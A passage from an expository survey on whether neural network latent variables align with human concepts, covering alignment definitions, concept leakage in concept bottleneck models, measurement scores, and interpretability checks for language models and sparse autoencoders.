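A block of variables can also represent a category. With one-hot encoding, a network represents the three shapes as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each variable takes only two values, so it can't increase at every step across three shapes, in any order. Together, the three variables determine the shape, and the block can be named after it. Similarly, a block of two variables can represent a full circle of hues by holding the sine and cosine of the hue angle.

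Because of this flexibility, a great deal depends on what "simulatable" means. If size and hue belong to one block, then (s + h, h), which failed D1 above, passes the block-wise version. The map is also invertible, and many people could do the subtraction to recover s. If all the concepts are in a single block, D1 excludes nothing, and only the requirement that a person can follow the map rules out an arbitrary invertible scramble.

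Marconato and colleagues intend each block to contain only "semantically compatible" concepts. They warn against combining the shape of a nose with the colour of the sky in one block, because a change in the nose could then alter the variables that represent the sky. But they provide no test of compatibility. In their preprint, they called compatibility a psychological issue, but they removed the remark when a referee asked for a reference. In the published version, they acknowledge that it is hard to find a single acceptable definition that involves the user's understanding.

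Their own examples show why. They regard rotating and shifting a pair of coordinates, then rescaling each one, as compatible. Their possible counterexample is a conformal map, which preserves the angles at which lines cross but can stretch some regions far more than others. Yet polar coordinates, which the block-wise definition was meant to include, become a conformal map if one replaces the distance with its logarithm. Taking a logarithm seems unlikely to determine whether people can follow a map. The mathematical type of a map is evidently a poor guide to whether it is simulatable, so researchers would have to test this on people.

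### Concepts that cause one another

Heated iron glows red, then orange, and eventually almost white, so changing its temperature also changes its colour. Marconato and colleagues treat this connection as part of what a person means by "temperature" and "colour". A person would not call a latent variable "temperature" if the variable for colour never changed along with it.

In one example, a representation of a piece of metal has three variables. M₁ holds the temperature in Celsius, M₂ holds the colour, and M₃ holds the temperature in Fahrenheit. Heating the metal changes all three, while changing only its colour, perhaps with paint, changes only M₂. If someone sets both the temperature and the colour, M₂ depends on the chosen colour and no longer on the temperature.

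Block-wise alignment does not require the blocks of concepts to be causally separate, so it needs no new condition when one block affects another. Heat affects the metal's colour, the colour affects the picture, and the picture affects M₂, so the machine does not need a rule that connects M₁ with M₂. Marconato and colleagues prove that when a block of concepts is fixed, interventions on all the other blocks do not affect the matching latent variables, and that fixing the block at different values gives those variables different averages.

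The game becomes harder, though, because heating the metal also moves M₂. A person who turns only the temperature knob could mistake M₂ for another temperature variable. She could also mistake a temperature variable for a colour variable if she sees the colour change only through heating. To tell them apart, she has to paint the metal while holding its temperature fixed, or heat it while keeping its colour the same. Marconato and colleagues consider block-wise alignment sufficient for name transfer here, as long as not too many factors change at once.

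### Editing the latent variables

In all these versions of the game, the person changes her own concepts and watches the latent variables. She may also want to change a latent variable and see how the model responds. A concept bottleneck model, for example, predicts a set of named concepts and then makes its final prediction from them alone, so she can overwrite a concept and see whether the prediction changes. Alignment does not guarantee that such an edit will have the effect she expects.

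Suppose a piece of iron is grey and cold, and she wants to know what the latent variables would be if it were at 1,000°C. There are two ways to find out:

1. She works out the consequences in her own causal model and then translates them. The iron would glow orange, so M₁ is 1,000 and M₂ has its value for orange.
2. She translates the change itself and lets the machine's causal model do the rest. She sets M₁ to 1,000. If the machine has no rule that connects M₁ with M₂, then M₂ keeps its value for grey.

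Let β be the map that translates her concepts into latent variables. Marconato and colleagues call the machine's causal model an aligned causal abstraction of hers if β is block-wise aligned and both routes give the same answer,

β[ p(H | do(H_I = h)) ] = p(M | do(M_J = β(h)))

for every set of concepts H_I that she might change and every value h she might choose. Here M_J stands for the latent variables that match H_I.

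In the example, both variables are aligned with her concepts, but the two routes give different answers. She asks about hot iron and gets an answer about hot iron that is still grey. This will be common with causally connected concepts, because a typical encoder computes each latent variable from the picture and not from the other variables, so editing one leaves the rest unchanged. Marconato and colleagues conclude that an aligned map is necessary for successful name transfer in this setting, but not sufficient if the machine's causal structure is very different from the person's. This difference matters most when she cannot see how a change would affect the picture itself and has to check her reasoning against the latent variables.

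Earlier definitions of causal abstraction do not require the translation to be simulatable, so a model could mirror someone's causal reasoning perfectly while encoding it in a way she could not follow.

### Defining a match by order alone

The fullest later revision comes from Barbiero and colleagues, who define the meaning of a concept by the changes that increase it. If a person considers an enlarged apple bigger than the original, the model's score for "size" must also rise. The amount doesn't matter, since units are a matter of convention. In general, if c_H is the person's score for a concept and c_M is the model's, then

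c_H(z) < c_H(z′) implies c_M(z) < c_M(z′)

where z is an object and z′ is the same object after a change. If nobody can carry out the change, any two objects that the person ranks differently will do. This is a practical advantage, because people can say which of two things is rounder without having a knob for roundness.

Direction also matters under this definition. The variable 1 − h passes D2 but fails here because it falls when hue rises. The stricter rule is reasonable for explanations, since with a reversed variable, a reader told that "a high value of hue" led to a prediction will think of red when the object was yellow. The rule is also easy to satisfy, because anyone who notices the reversed scale can flip the sign.

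*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) describes a similar reversal with yes-or-no concepts. A model's concepts have Latin labels, and translating them into a person's English concepts gives consistent predictions even though each Latin label means the opposite of its English counterpart. Consistent predictions therefore do not determine what the labels mean. The paper proposes using a probe, a simple model trained to find the closest match, and then swapping the labels.

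The order-based definition has no separate version of D1, and hardly needs one for a concept with a continuous scale. For example, the variable s + 0.05h depends only slightly on hue, but it still puts some objects in the wrong order. An object of size 0.50 and hue 1 scores 0.55, while a larger one of size 0.52 and hue 0 scores 0.52. More generally, if hue affected the score at some size, objects of that size would have a range of scores, and every larger object would have to score above that range. This is possible at isolated sizes, but not at every size on a continuous scale.

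D1 matters for yes-or-no concepts, which Barbiero and colleagues treat as a special case. They require the model to score every object that has the property higher than any object that lacks it. Suppose a model scores large hearts at 0.9 for "heart", small hearts at 0.7, and everything else at 0.1. The order is correct, but the score also depends on the heart's size, which D1 would forbid. This can't happen if the scores can only be 0 or 1, because the model must then classify objects exactly as the person does.

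This special case also suggests a way to handle categories. "Is it a heart?" has an order of sorts, from no to yes, even though shape does not. But the three yes-or-no questions about shape aren't separate concepts in the sense of D1, because setting "heart" to yes forces "square" to no. A workable definition might keep the three variables in one block, as block-wise alignment does, and apply the order-based condition to each variable in the block. That would replace the vague requirement of simulatability with one researchers could check, at least for categories.

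Barbiero and colleagues also tested whether a model that closely reproduces a person's scores preserves their order. They trained a network to minimize its error in matching simulated human scores. It had the lowest average error of the three models they compared, but its predictions fell in several places when arranged from the lowest human score to the highest. A model can therefore score every object almost correctly and still misjudge which of two objects has more of a property.

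They also construct a concept score meant to respect the order by design, using a direction in the latent space along which each higher-ranked object lies further than its lower-ranked partner. Their proof covers only the pairs used to build the score and assumes that the differences between partners are linearly independent. That assumption fails if the pairs include all three from three ranked objects, because the difference between the highest and the lowest is the sum of the other two. Using only neighbouring pairs avoids this particular problem. None of the existing methods they compare builds the order into its architecture; at best, a method encourages it during training or corrects it afterwards.

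*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) puts the idea into practice by tying learned concepts to prototypes that people can inspect. According to Barbiero and colleagues, someone who finds that a concept has the wrong meaning can use the prototypes to correct it after training. Marconato, Passerini and Teso introduced GlanceNets in 2022, along with an earlier version of the definition. GlanceNets instead try to learn aligned variables from the start, using an autoencoder and some labelled concepts. Marconato and colleagues later criticised this approach for aligning the variables with the generative factors instead of a person's concepts, and for being unable to handle concepts that are not disentangled.

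Other researchers use "alignment" for a looser resemblance, in which the things a model represents as similar are the ones people judge similar. *Concept Alignment* (2024) warns that this resemblance does not guarantee that the model uses human concepts in a human way. For example, rotating the axes for size and hue by 45°, as in the third section, leaves all the distances between objects unchanged. A comparison of distances would therefore show a perfect match, even though both new variables mix size with hue and break D1. Conversely, the pair (s³, h) satisfies D1 and D2 but changes the distances.

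### How much alignment is enough?

As the previous section explained, perfect alignment is neither sufficient for understanding nor strictly necessary. In the grey iron example, even an attentive person gets a misleading answer from aligned variables. Marconato and colleagues do not require perfect alignment, and accept matches that are only approximate or that hold only for the values that occur.

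A small violation can do little harm. The variable s + 0.05h breaks D1, but if sizes and hues are independent and evenly spread, it misjudges which of two random objects is larger in only about one pair in 60, compared with one in four for s + h. That could be accurate enough for sorting parcels by size, but might not be for comparing two nearly identical objects.

Even sin 10s can satisfy D2 if the definition is restricted to the values that occur. It does so when no object is larger than 0.157, because the variable then rises steadily with size. This relaxation is sensible as long as the objects stay small. Once larger ones appear, the same reading can correspond to several sizes, and the user can't tell from the reading alone that the label is no longer reliable.

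In the published reviews, a referee for Marconato and colleagues argued that researchers cannot generally verify that a representation is aligned with a person's concepts, because they usually have no access to those concepts. Marconato and colleagues replied that H contains only concepts people can put into words, so people can label examples, although this is expensive. This answers the objection only for labelled examples, because D1 concerns every combination of the other concepts, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of concepts. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, so a person who labels a few hundred pictures will not see most of them. Researchers can therefore only estimate alignment from a sample, except when the vocabulary is very small.

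## Concept leakage and the measurement of alignment

If people can label examples with their concepts, researchers can also train a network on those labels, so that each latent variable has a name from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this in two steps. The first step turns a picture x into scores c for a list of concepts that people chose, and the second predicts the answer y from those scores alone:

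x → c → y

"Concept Bottleneck Models" tests its method on two tasks. In one, models grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis on a four-level scale from 36,369 X-rays by first predicting concepts that radiologists use. In the other, they identify bird species from the 11,788 photographs in the CUB dataset by first predicting 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. The models predicted the concepts accurately and did about as well on the final answer as networks without a bottleneck.

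Matching a concept score to a yes-or-no label does not guarantee that the score aligns with the human concept. The score matches the label whenever it falls on the right side of a cut-off, whatever other information it contains.

### Right label, extra information

Marconato and colleagues discuss a case from Havasi and others in which a model has to tell cats from dogs using only "has fur" and "has a tail". Nearly all cats and dogs have both, so the concepts should be useless for the task. But if the fur score is 0.97 for cats and 0.93 for dogs, the second step can separate the animals perfectly by checking whether the score is above 0.95. The fur concept would still be 100 percent accurate, because every score rounds to 1, and an explanation would attribute the result to fur. This is called concept leakage, where a variable named after one concept carries information about something else.

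How easily it happens depends on the training. If the second step learns from the true labels, it never sees the difference between 0.97 and 0.93 and can't learn to use it. If the two steps learn together, the network has an incentive to create such differences. Joint training minimises

error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts

and Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, set λ to 1 for the X-rays but to only 0.01 for the birds. At 0.01, a change that lowers the first error by one unit is worth making even if it raises the second by 99. They acknowledge that their results depend heavily on this weight.

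*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme example with handwritten digits. The two concepts are "is a 4" and "is a 5", the task is to decide whether a digit is odd or even, and the dataset contains no 4s or 5s. The correct value of both concepts is "no" for every picture, so they cannot help with the task. Yet the raw concept scores gave more accurate odd-or-even predictions than the rounded ones did. Presumably a 9 looks a little more like a 4 than a 2 does, and the second step can use that resemblance.

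Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, built artificial data in which the concept labels contain no information about the answer. Models that passed on raw scores were still highly accurate. Rounding the scores first reduced accuracy to about 0.5, which is chance.

Rounding is therefore effective in simple cases, but Mahinpei and colleagues warn that it cannot be a complete remedy. A rounded score that always equals the true label carries no extra information, so rounded scores can leak only through their mistakes. Real networks do make mistakes, and these can follow a pattern. If a network misses the tails of cats more often than those of dogs, a score of "no tail" is evidence of a cat. Rounding also discards the network's uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep some of it by running the network repeatedly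 with random parts switched off, rounding the scores in each run and averaging the results. When they averaged unrounded scores instead, accuracy rose again, which they took as a sign that leakage had returned.

### Labels that the picture does not support

In the bird collection, every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, so a photograph in which a branch hides the belly still has a label for belly colour. A network can match that label only by identifying the species from something else in the picture, such as the wings, and inferring its usual belly colour.

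Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps to find the pixels that affected each concept score, but the maps did not pick out the body part the concept referred to. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) similarly reports that, for one picture of a sparrow, the maps for "brown upperparts", "striped breast" and "bill shorter than head" were much alike. A user who saw only the upperparts map might think the model had used the right region, even though the same pixels also determined the bill score.

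Saliency maps are limited evidence, as the example of the red sports car showed. The problem may also come more from the labels than from the models, as *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues. It points out that labelling each picture separately makes it possible to mark a concept as present only when it is visible, and warns against concluding from the bird experiments alone that bottleneck models can't base concepts on the right parts of a picture.

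Accurate labels do not solve every problem, however. *GlanceNets* (2022) includes a test on dSprites in which every image is labeled correctly.

1. Train an encoder on sprites in the exact centre of the picture, with full labels for shape and size.
2. Freeze the encoder, so that its variables can't adapt to a new task.
3. Show it sprites of all shapes and sizes near the top-right and bottom-left corners.
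4. Train a new classifier to tell from the shape and size variables alone which of the two corners is nearer.

The corner has nothing to do with shape or size, so the classifier should do no better than guessing unless leakage occurs. Position never varied in training, so nothing pushed the encoder to keep it out of the other two variables. Tests on centred sprites would not detect this fault, because the labels match and no variable can reveal a position that never changes.

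### Measuring the leak

Marconato and colleagues turn this test into a definition. Let M be the named variables, let S be the stray factors that they are not supposed to encode, and let Y be a label that depends only on S. In the dSprites test, M stands for shape and size, S is position and Y is the corner. The leakage Λ is how much the named variables improve the best possible prediction of Y:

Λ = max over q of E[log q(Y | X)] − max over r of E[log r(Y)]

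Here q is a predictor that gets information about the picture X only through M, r is a predictor with no input, and E is an average over pictures. Each term gives a predictor a higher score when it assigns a higher probability to the correct label.

Suppose the two corners are equally common. The best predictor with no input gives each a probability of 0.5, which scores −1 with logarithms to base 2. If a predictor using the leaky variables assigns a probability of 0.8 to the corner it predicts and is right 80 percent of the time, it scores −0.72, so Λ is 0.28 bits. If the leaky variables reveal the corner perfectly, Λ is 1 bit.

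The pictures must come from interventions on S. Otherwise, in the toy collection, a variable that tracks only colour would seem to leak 0.53 bits about size. If someone sets each object's size by tossing a coin and leaves the colours alone, Λ is correctly zero.

Marconato and colleagues prove that

I(M; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(S; Y)

where I is mutual information. The upper bound holds because the variables can't reveal more about the label than the stray factors do. The lower bound is the information that the variables carry about the label, and for an encoder with no randomness Λ equals it exactly.

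They also prove that Λ is zero if M carries no information about S. Aligned variables satisfy this condition, so they cannot leak. On this account, leakage in the cat and dog example occurs because the fur variable responds to a factor other than fur. Havasi and others instead attribute it to using a continuous score for a yes-or-no concept. The two explanations are compatible, since the continuous score leaves room for the extra information and rounding removes most of that room.

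### A step that runs the wrong way

In their preprint, Marconato and colleagues also claim the converse, that Λ is zero only if the named variables contain no information about the stray factors. Their argument for this claim, which would make Λ a complete test, is mistaken.

The argument relies on the data-processing inequality, which says that processing cannot add information. The label is computed from S, so M can't reveal more about the label than it reveals about S:

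I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; S)

The preprint reverses this inequality and so concludes that I(M; S) must be zero when Λ is zero. The correct inequality allows I(M; S) to take any value even then.

For example, suppose each sprite appears at random in one of the four corners of the picture, and the label is whether it is on the left or the right. If the variable named "size" leaks whether the sprite is high or low, it carries a full bit about position, but that bit doesn't help tell left from right, so Λ is zero.

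Testing the two directions separately can miss information about position. A variable could be 1 in the top-right and bottom-left corners and 0 in the other two, like A xor B in the coin example. It would pass separate tests for left versus right and high versus low, but carry one bit about position. The dSprites test can miss information in a similar way. If sprites could appear anywhere in the square, a variable that tracked position along the other diagonal, from top left to bottom right, would not help predict which of the two chosen corners was nearer.

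The journal version, published later in 2023, repeats the step. The main result still holds, because the proof that aligned variables do not leak doesn't depend on that step. But a Λ of zero shows only that the variables don't leak information about the tested label. One can fix this by choosing a label that identifies the stray factors completely, such as which of the four corners the sprite is in. Then Y and S contain the same information, the lower bound becomes I(M; S), and a Λ of zero rules out a leak. With many stray factors, the label needs very many values, which requires a lot of data.

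### What the usual scores miss

Even a perfect leakage test would not establish alignment. The variable sin 10s from the previous section depends only on size, so it has no leakage, but a person can't read sizes from it. Researchers need to test both that each variable responds to only one concept (D1) and that it rises or falls steadily with that concept (D2). Most published scores measure at most one of these properties.

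Concept accuracy, the most common score, covers neither, as the fur example showed.

The mutual information gap for a factor is the difference between the amounts of information that the two most informative latent variables carry about it, divided by the factor's entropy, which is 1 bit in the examples here. In the toy collection, a perfect size variable carries 1 bit about size and a perfect colour variable carries 0.53 bits about size, so the gap for size is 0.47. The gap for colour is the same. If we replace the colour variable with typicality, the entangled variable from the second section, the gaps become 1 for size and 0.53 for colour, because typicality carries no information about either factor alone. The entangled encoder therefore averages 0.77, well above the 0.47 of the disentangled one. The gap is also zero for a temperature that a network stores in both Celsius and Fahrenheit,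 although alignment allows this. It doesn't test D2 either, because swapping the two halves of the size scale leaves the mutual information unchanged.

The DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) metric is computed by training a model to predict the factors from the latent variables and checking whether each variable is important for only one factor. In 2022 Marconato, Passerini and Teso proposed a linear form, in which the predictions are weighted sums of the latent variables. If every factor is predicted perfectly and each variable is used for only one factor, D1 and D2 hold.

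Consider size s and hue h, independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, and two latent variables, M₁ = (s + h)/2 and M₂ = h. The first mixes size with hue, and the second is pure hue. Since s = 2M₁ − M₂ and h = M₂, the regression gives this matrix (leaving aside a small penalty that researchers add to keep the coefficients sparse):

| | Coefficient for size | Coefficient for hue | Score of the row |
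|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ = (s + h)/2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| M₂ = h | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A row scores 1 if all its weight is on one factor and 0 if the weight is evenly divided, ignoring signs. The average is 0.5, which correctly indicates a problem, but the wrong variable gets the low score. M₁, the mixture, scores 1, while M₂, which is pure hue, scores 0. This is because recovering size from M₁ requires using M₂ to subtract the hue. Someone who used the matrix to name the variables would call M₁ "size".

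The linear form can also reject aligned variables. The pair (s³, h) satisfies D1 and D2, but a linear function of s³ explains only 84 percent of the variation in size. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and now recommend testing the two conditions separately.

For D1, they suggest the interventional robustness score, which estimates EMPIDA from data. Correlations in the collection do not distort the score, and it would show that M₁ is the mixture. The score does not test D2, so sin 10s passes.

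For D2 they suggest a rank correlation across pairs of interventions on one factor, which measures whether larger changes in the factor go with larger changes in the average reading. For example, objects of sizes 0, 3 and 5 might have average readings of 0, 1 and 4. The readings rise with size, as D2 requires, but the step from 0 to 3 changes the size more and the reading less than the step from 3 to 5, so the rank correlation across the three pairs is only 0.5. The score thus penalises curved relationships, the same fault that Marconato and colleagues find in linear DCI. A rank correlation between the sizes themselves and the average readings would be 1 here, and seems the better choice.

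None of these scores suits cases where one concept causes another, such as when the temperature of heated iron changes its colour. Marconato and colleagues leave that problem open.

### Concepts in text and speech

In a language model, a concept usually corresponds to a subspace, a set of directions in the space of activations. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) proposes four measures for such subspaces. Retention is how accurately a simple classifier can predict the concept from inside the subspace, and leakage is how accurately it can do so from outside it. Purity is how badly a classifier predicts a second concept from inside the subspace, and interference is how badly it does so once the subspace has been removed. The paper uses "leakage" for information about the concept that the subspace has failed to capture, whereas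 concept leakage in the sense used above shows up as low purity.

They applied the measures to BERT, a language model, using short biographies of people with 28 professions and two genders. An ordinary classifier and LEACE, a method designed for erasing concepts, each found a subspace from which gender was as easy to predict as from the whole representation. But a good deal of information about gender remained outside the classifier's subspace, while almost none remained outside LEACE's. At least two different subspaces could therefore be called "the" gender subspace, and an analyst who measured only retention would not notice the difference between them.

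With both methods, the profession subspace also contained some information about gender. This could be concept leakage, but because some professions have far more men than women, even a perfect profession variable would predict gender to some extent. The toy collection example has the same problem, but here we can't randomly assign the gender of real nurses. Naowarat and colleagues note that high purity cannot be achieved when the concepts themselves are entangled.

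They also tested HuBERT, a speech model, on speech sounds and speaker identity. LEACE guarantees that no information about a concept that a linear classifier can use remains outside the subspace, but only for the data used to find the subspace, and the guarantee failed for new speakers. Using 1,172 speakers instead of 40 to find the subspace helped only a little when it stayed at 40 dimensions. Enlarging it to as many as 700 dimensions captured more about the speakers but also let in more information about the sounds. A concept with an open-ended list of values, such as speaker identity, is evidently hard to confine to a few variables.

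### Sliders and target pictures

All the scores so far compare variables with labels, but alignment is supposed to help people. Ross, Chen and colleagues tested people directly in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (2021). They asked each participant to match a target picture by moving sliders, one for each latent variable, while the model redrew its own picture in response. Someone who can see what each slider does can set them one after another, but if every slider changes several things at once, she has to keep going back to correct the earlier ones.

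On artificial data, performance on this task separated entangled from disentangled models more reliably than the alternatives tested. On a real data set, it distinguished between methods that researchers had believed, but never shown, to differ in interpretability. Results from small think-aloud sessions agreed with those from larger experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

This is better evidence about usability than any of the scores, and it needs no list of true factors. However, it reverses the knob game, because participants change the latent variables and watch the picture. This matters for the pair in the matrix. With M₂ held still, moving M₁ changes only the object's size, so a participant would reasonably call that slider "size". But using the *value* of M₁ to judge the size of a new object would mislead her, because a small red object can have the same value as a large yellow one.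 The second slider, which changes size and hue together, would slow her down and lower the model's result. She would then blame the wrong slider, which is the same error that linear DCI produces.

People can also get better at the task by practicing matching pictures, without attaching a name to any slider. The task requires a model that can generate images, so for a classifier or a bottleneck model without a decoder, researchers would have to ask people to predict the scores instead.

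### Refusing, splitting and exact sums

GlanceNets were designed to prevent leakage in both situations described so far. The encoder has two groups of variables. One is trained on concept labels and feeds a simple linear classifier. The other is used only to reconstruct the image, so it can hold information that might otherwise leak into the concept variables. To handle inputs unlike the training data, the network rejects an image if it cannot reconstruct it accurately or if the latent variables fall outside the region of every known class. In the dSprites test, this means rejecting sprites near the corners.

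Refusal prevents a misleading explanation but doesn't fix the faulty variables. An encoder trained only on sprites in the centre still has no clean concept of shape elsewhere in the picture. The method also needs a fair number of concept labels, and Marconato and colleagues say it is still an open problem how to get them from the particular person who will use the model.

Two methods from 2026 take trained networks and split variables that respond to several unrelated things. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from an image classifier in which each class depends on at most five features. It groups the images that activate a feature by which hidden units are on or off, and treats each group as a separate concept. In tests on classifiers trained on a mixture of birds and cars, the method separated the birds from the cars in every feature that responded to both,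 without being given bird or car labels.

Birds and cars are easy concepts to separate, so this is a minimum requirement. Norrenbrock and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no concept labels, which is the size of the set of answers a classifier must return to include the right one with a guaranteed frequency. If the classifier's features respond to irrelevant things, the set has to include more wrong answers. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, splitting the features reduced the sets to 66 percent of their earlier size when the right answer was included 88 percent of the time. This shows that the mixing was harmful and that splitting removed some of it, but not that a person would recognise the resulting concepts.

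*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) splits a unit into subunits according to its inputs. If a unit responds to dogs, violins and oceans, the signals for each concept probably come from different units in the layer below. DUNE groups the unit's strongest responses by where the signals came from and creates one subunit for each group. An incoming connection that matters mainly for oceans goes to the ocean subunit with its full weight. If no group dominates a connection, its weight is divided equally among the three subunits. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so the subunits sum to the original unit and the network's output stays exactly the same.

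The drawback of this exactness is that the network still adds the subunits together before it uses them, so if "dog" and "ocean" were mixed up in its decision before, they still are. But the analyst is better able to see the mixture and change one part of it. Because of the shared connections, the ocean subunit can also still respond somewhat to dogs.

### Known and unknown concepts in a language model

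Steerling-8B, the language model that Barbiero and colleagues examined, is the most ambitious attempt to build named concepts into a model. It has about 33,000 labelled concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how their company, Guide Labs, trained it. They began by creating the labels, because no existing list of concepts was large enough. An automated system extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into the 33,000 concepts. It then labelled more than a trillion tokens of text, one passage at a time.

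The model has a concept layer just before the point where it chooses the next token. The score ℓ_y for each possible token y is a sum,

ℓ_y = φ₁(y) + φ₂(y) + … + φₙ(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is whatever no concept accounts for. No list of labelled concepts could cover everything in a text, so the model also has unlabelled concepts to hold the rest. The idea comes from earlier image models, which had a channel for known concepts and another for unknown ones, and a penalty that pushed the two towards orthogonal directions. Without an unknown channel, information that has no label would have to leak into the named concepts or be lost.

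Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the concept layer over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made predictions slightly worse, but the gap did not widen as the models grew. The larger models also predicted the labelled concepts more accurately and separated known from unknown more cleanly. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. These results are strong evidence that a model can use named concepts without becoming much less capable.

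The evidence that the labels are right is weaker. Madsen and colleagues themselves describe how a variable labelled "sports" could also encode gender. Its calculated contribution φ to the next token would be correct, and changing the variable would have exactly the predicted effect, but the label would leave out part of what the variable encodes. Keeping known and unknown concepts orthogonal doesn't prevent this. In the toy collection, size and typicality are uncorrelated, although typicality depends on size. Mahinpei and colleagues likewise found that a method for making concept variables uncorrelated still let each one encode several concepts.

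The labels also have the same weakness as those of the bird photographs. A label for a whole passage does not identify the words that express the concept, so a variable can match it by responding to anything that tends to appear in the same passages. But anyone can edit text, which is an advantage over photographs of birds. To check the "sports" variable for gender, an analyst could take reports of football matches, change the players' names and pronouns, and leave everything else unchanged. If the variable's value changes, its label is incomplete. Such edits are interventions, but with 33,000 concepts there are more than 500 million pairs to check.

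## Understandable descriptions and faithful ones

The label "sports" on a variable in Steerling-8B is easy to understand even if it leaves out part of what the variable encodes. Alignment concerns how a description relates to the reader's concepts, while faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes. A description can have either property without the other.

Suppose a network sorts the toys from the earlier collection and rejects exactly the red ones. The description "it rejects large toys" uses only familiar concepts and predicts the right decision for 90 percent of the toys, because most large toys are red and most small ones are not. But it is false, because the network would accept a large red toy if someone painted it blue. The description "it rejects a toy when 0.8 times variable 12 minus 1.3 times variable 40 exceeds 0.2" could be exactly true of the same network,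 but most people couldn't tell which toys it describes.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, call an explanation faithful when the role it gives to an internal state is the role that state actually plays in producing the output. Aligned variables do not guarantee faithful explanations. Suppose a network has perfectly aligned variables for size and colour but bases its decision on colour alone. The name "size" is correct for the first variable, but an explanation of the decision that cites size is still false.

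### Finding what one expects

One objection to using human concepts is that people who look for them in a network will tend to find them, whether or not the network uses them. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) warns of this confirmation bias in work on image classifiers.

One method he criticises, activation maximisation, adjusts the pixels of an image until a chosen unit of the network responds as strongly as possible. A person then looks at the resulting picture, which is usually strange, and decides what the unit stands for. In a well-known example, three runs on a single unit, with only slightly different starting images and settings, produced pictures in which people could make out cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies. Classifiers also rely on textures that people seldom notice, so a viewer may pick out the cat and miss the texture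 that matters.

Network dissection, developed by Bau and others in 2017, relies less on the viewer's impressions. People first outline concepts in a set of images. The method then compares each outlined region with the region where a unit is most active, dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Bau and others counted a unit as matching a concept if this score exceeded 0.04. Two regions of equal size reach 0.04 when they share only about 8 percent of their area, and even the best examples shown scored no more than about 0.3. Mixing the units together by a rotation reduced the number of matches, so the matches weren't pure chance, but they are weak grounds for calling a unit an "airplane" unit.

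A label also depends on the examples used to find it. Joshi and colleagues point out that if the honest texts are also more formal than the dishonest ones, a feature that separates the two may just as well track formality.

Confirmation bias is therefore a good reason to distrust a label that merely looks right, but a weaker reason to give up human concepts, because descriptions in unfamiliar terms can also be false and familiar ones can be tested. For example, repainting a toy is enough to disprove the label "it rejects large toys." Testing labels does not correct the separate bias of looking only for concepts that people already have.

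### Readable labels from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether readable labels show that a language model has learned anything. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of copies with random weights. In the first, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same average and spread as the trained weights. In the second, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and randomised everything else. The third was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of every token, so that the same word had a different input each time it appeared.

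They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature after seeing texts that activated it. To score the description, a language model read passages with certain tokens highlighted and judged, from the description alone, whether the highlighted tokens were the ones that activated the feature.

For the largest model, the random copies' scores overlapped with the trained model's, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the random copies scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

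A network with random weights cannot predict text, but it treats the same word in much the same way each time, so one of its features can respond to "Tuesday", for example, and be labeled accurately. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they were more abstract. The average score did not reflect this difference.

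So a high average score is not evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. The score needs to be compared with a baseline. If random networks score nearly as well, most of the score comes from the structure of text and the design of the network. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that the experiment does not show that the labels of trained models are wrong, or that sparse autoencoders find nothing of interest in those models.

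Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. They either froze some of its parts at random values or kept each feature's direction close to a random starting point. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In the second version, however, a direction could move by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a good deal of room for learning.

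Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data is more troubling. They built activations from 3,200 known features, all equally common. One widely used type of autoencoder reconstructed the activations fairly well, accounting for about 67 percent of the variance, but recovered only three of the features. Another type recovered nearly all of them, but only 43 percent when some features were much rarer than others, as in real text.

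### Information that a model uses

A probe, or simple classifier, may be able to predict a concept from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that concept. BERT had at least two subspaces that predicted gender equally well, and Joshi and colleagues note that a probe's accuracy does not show which direction, if any, a model uses.

Freiesleben proposes a stricter test. Part of a model represents a concept if it meets two conditions:

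1. **Coactivation.** The part is active when the input is an instance of the concept.
2. **Functional role.** Removing or changing the part removes or changes the role that the concept plays in the model's predictions.

In the toy-sorting network, the colour variable meets both conditions. The size variable meets only the first, because fixing it at any value would not change any of the network's decisions.

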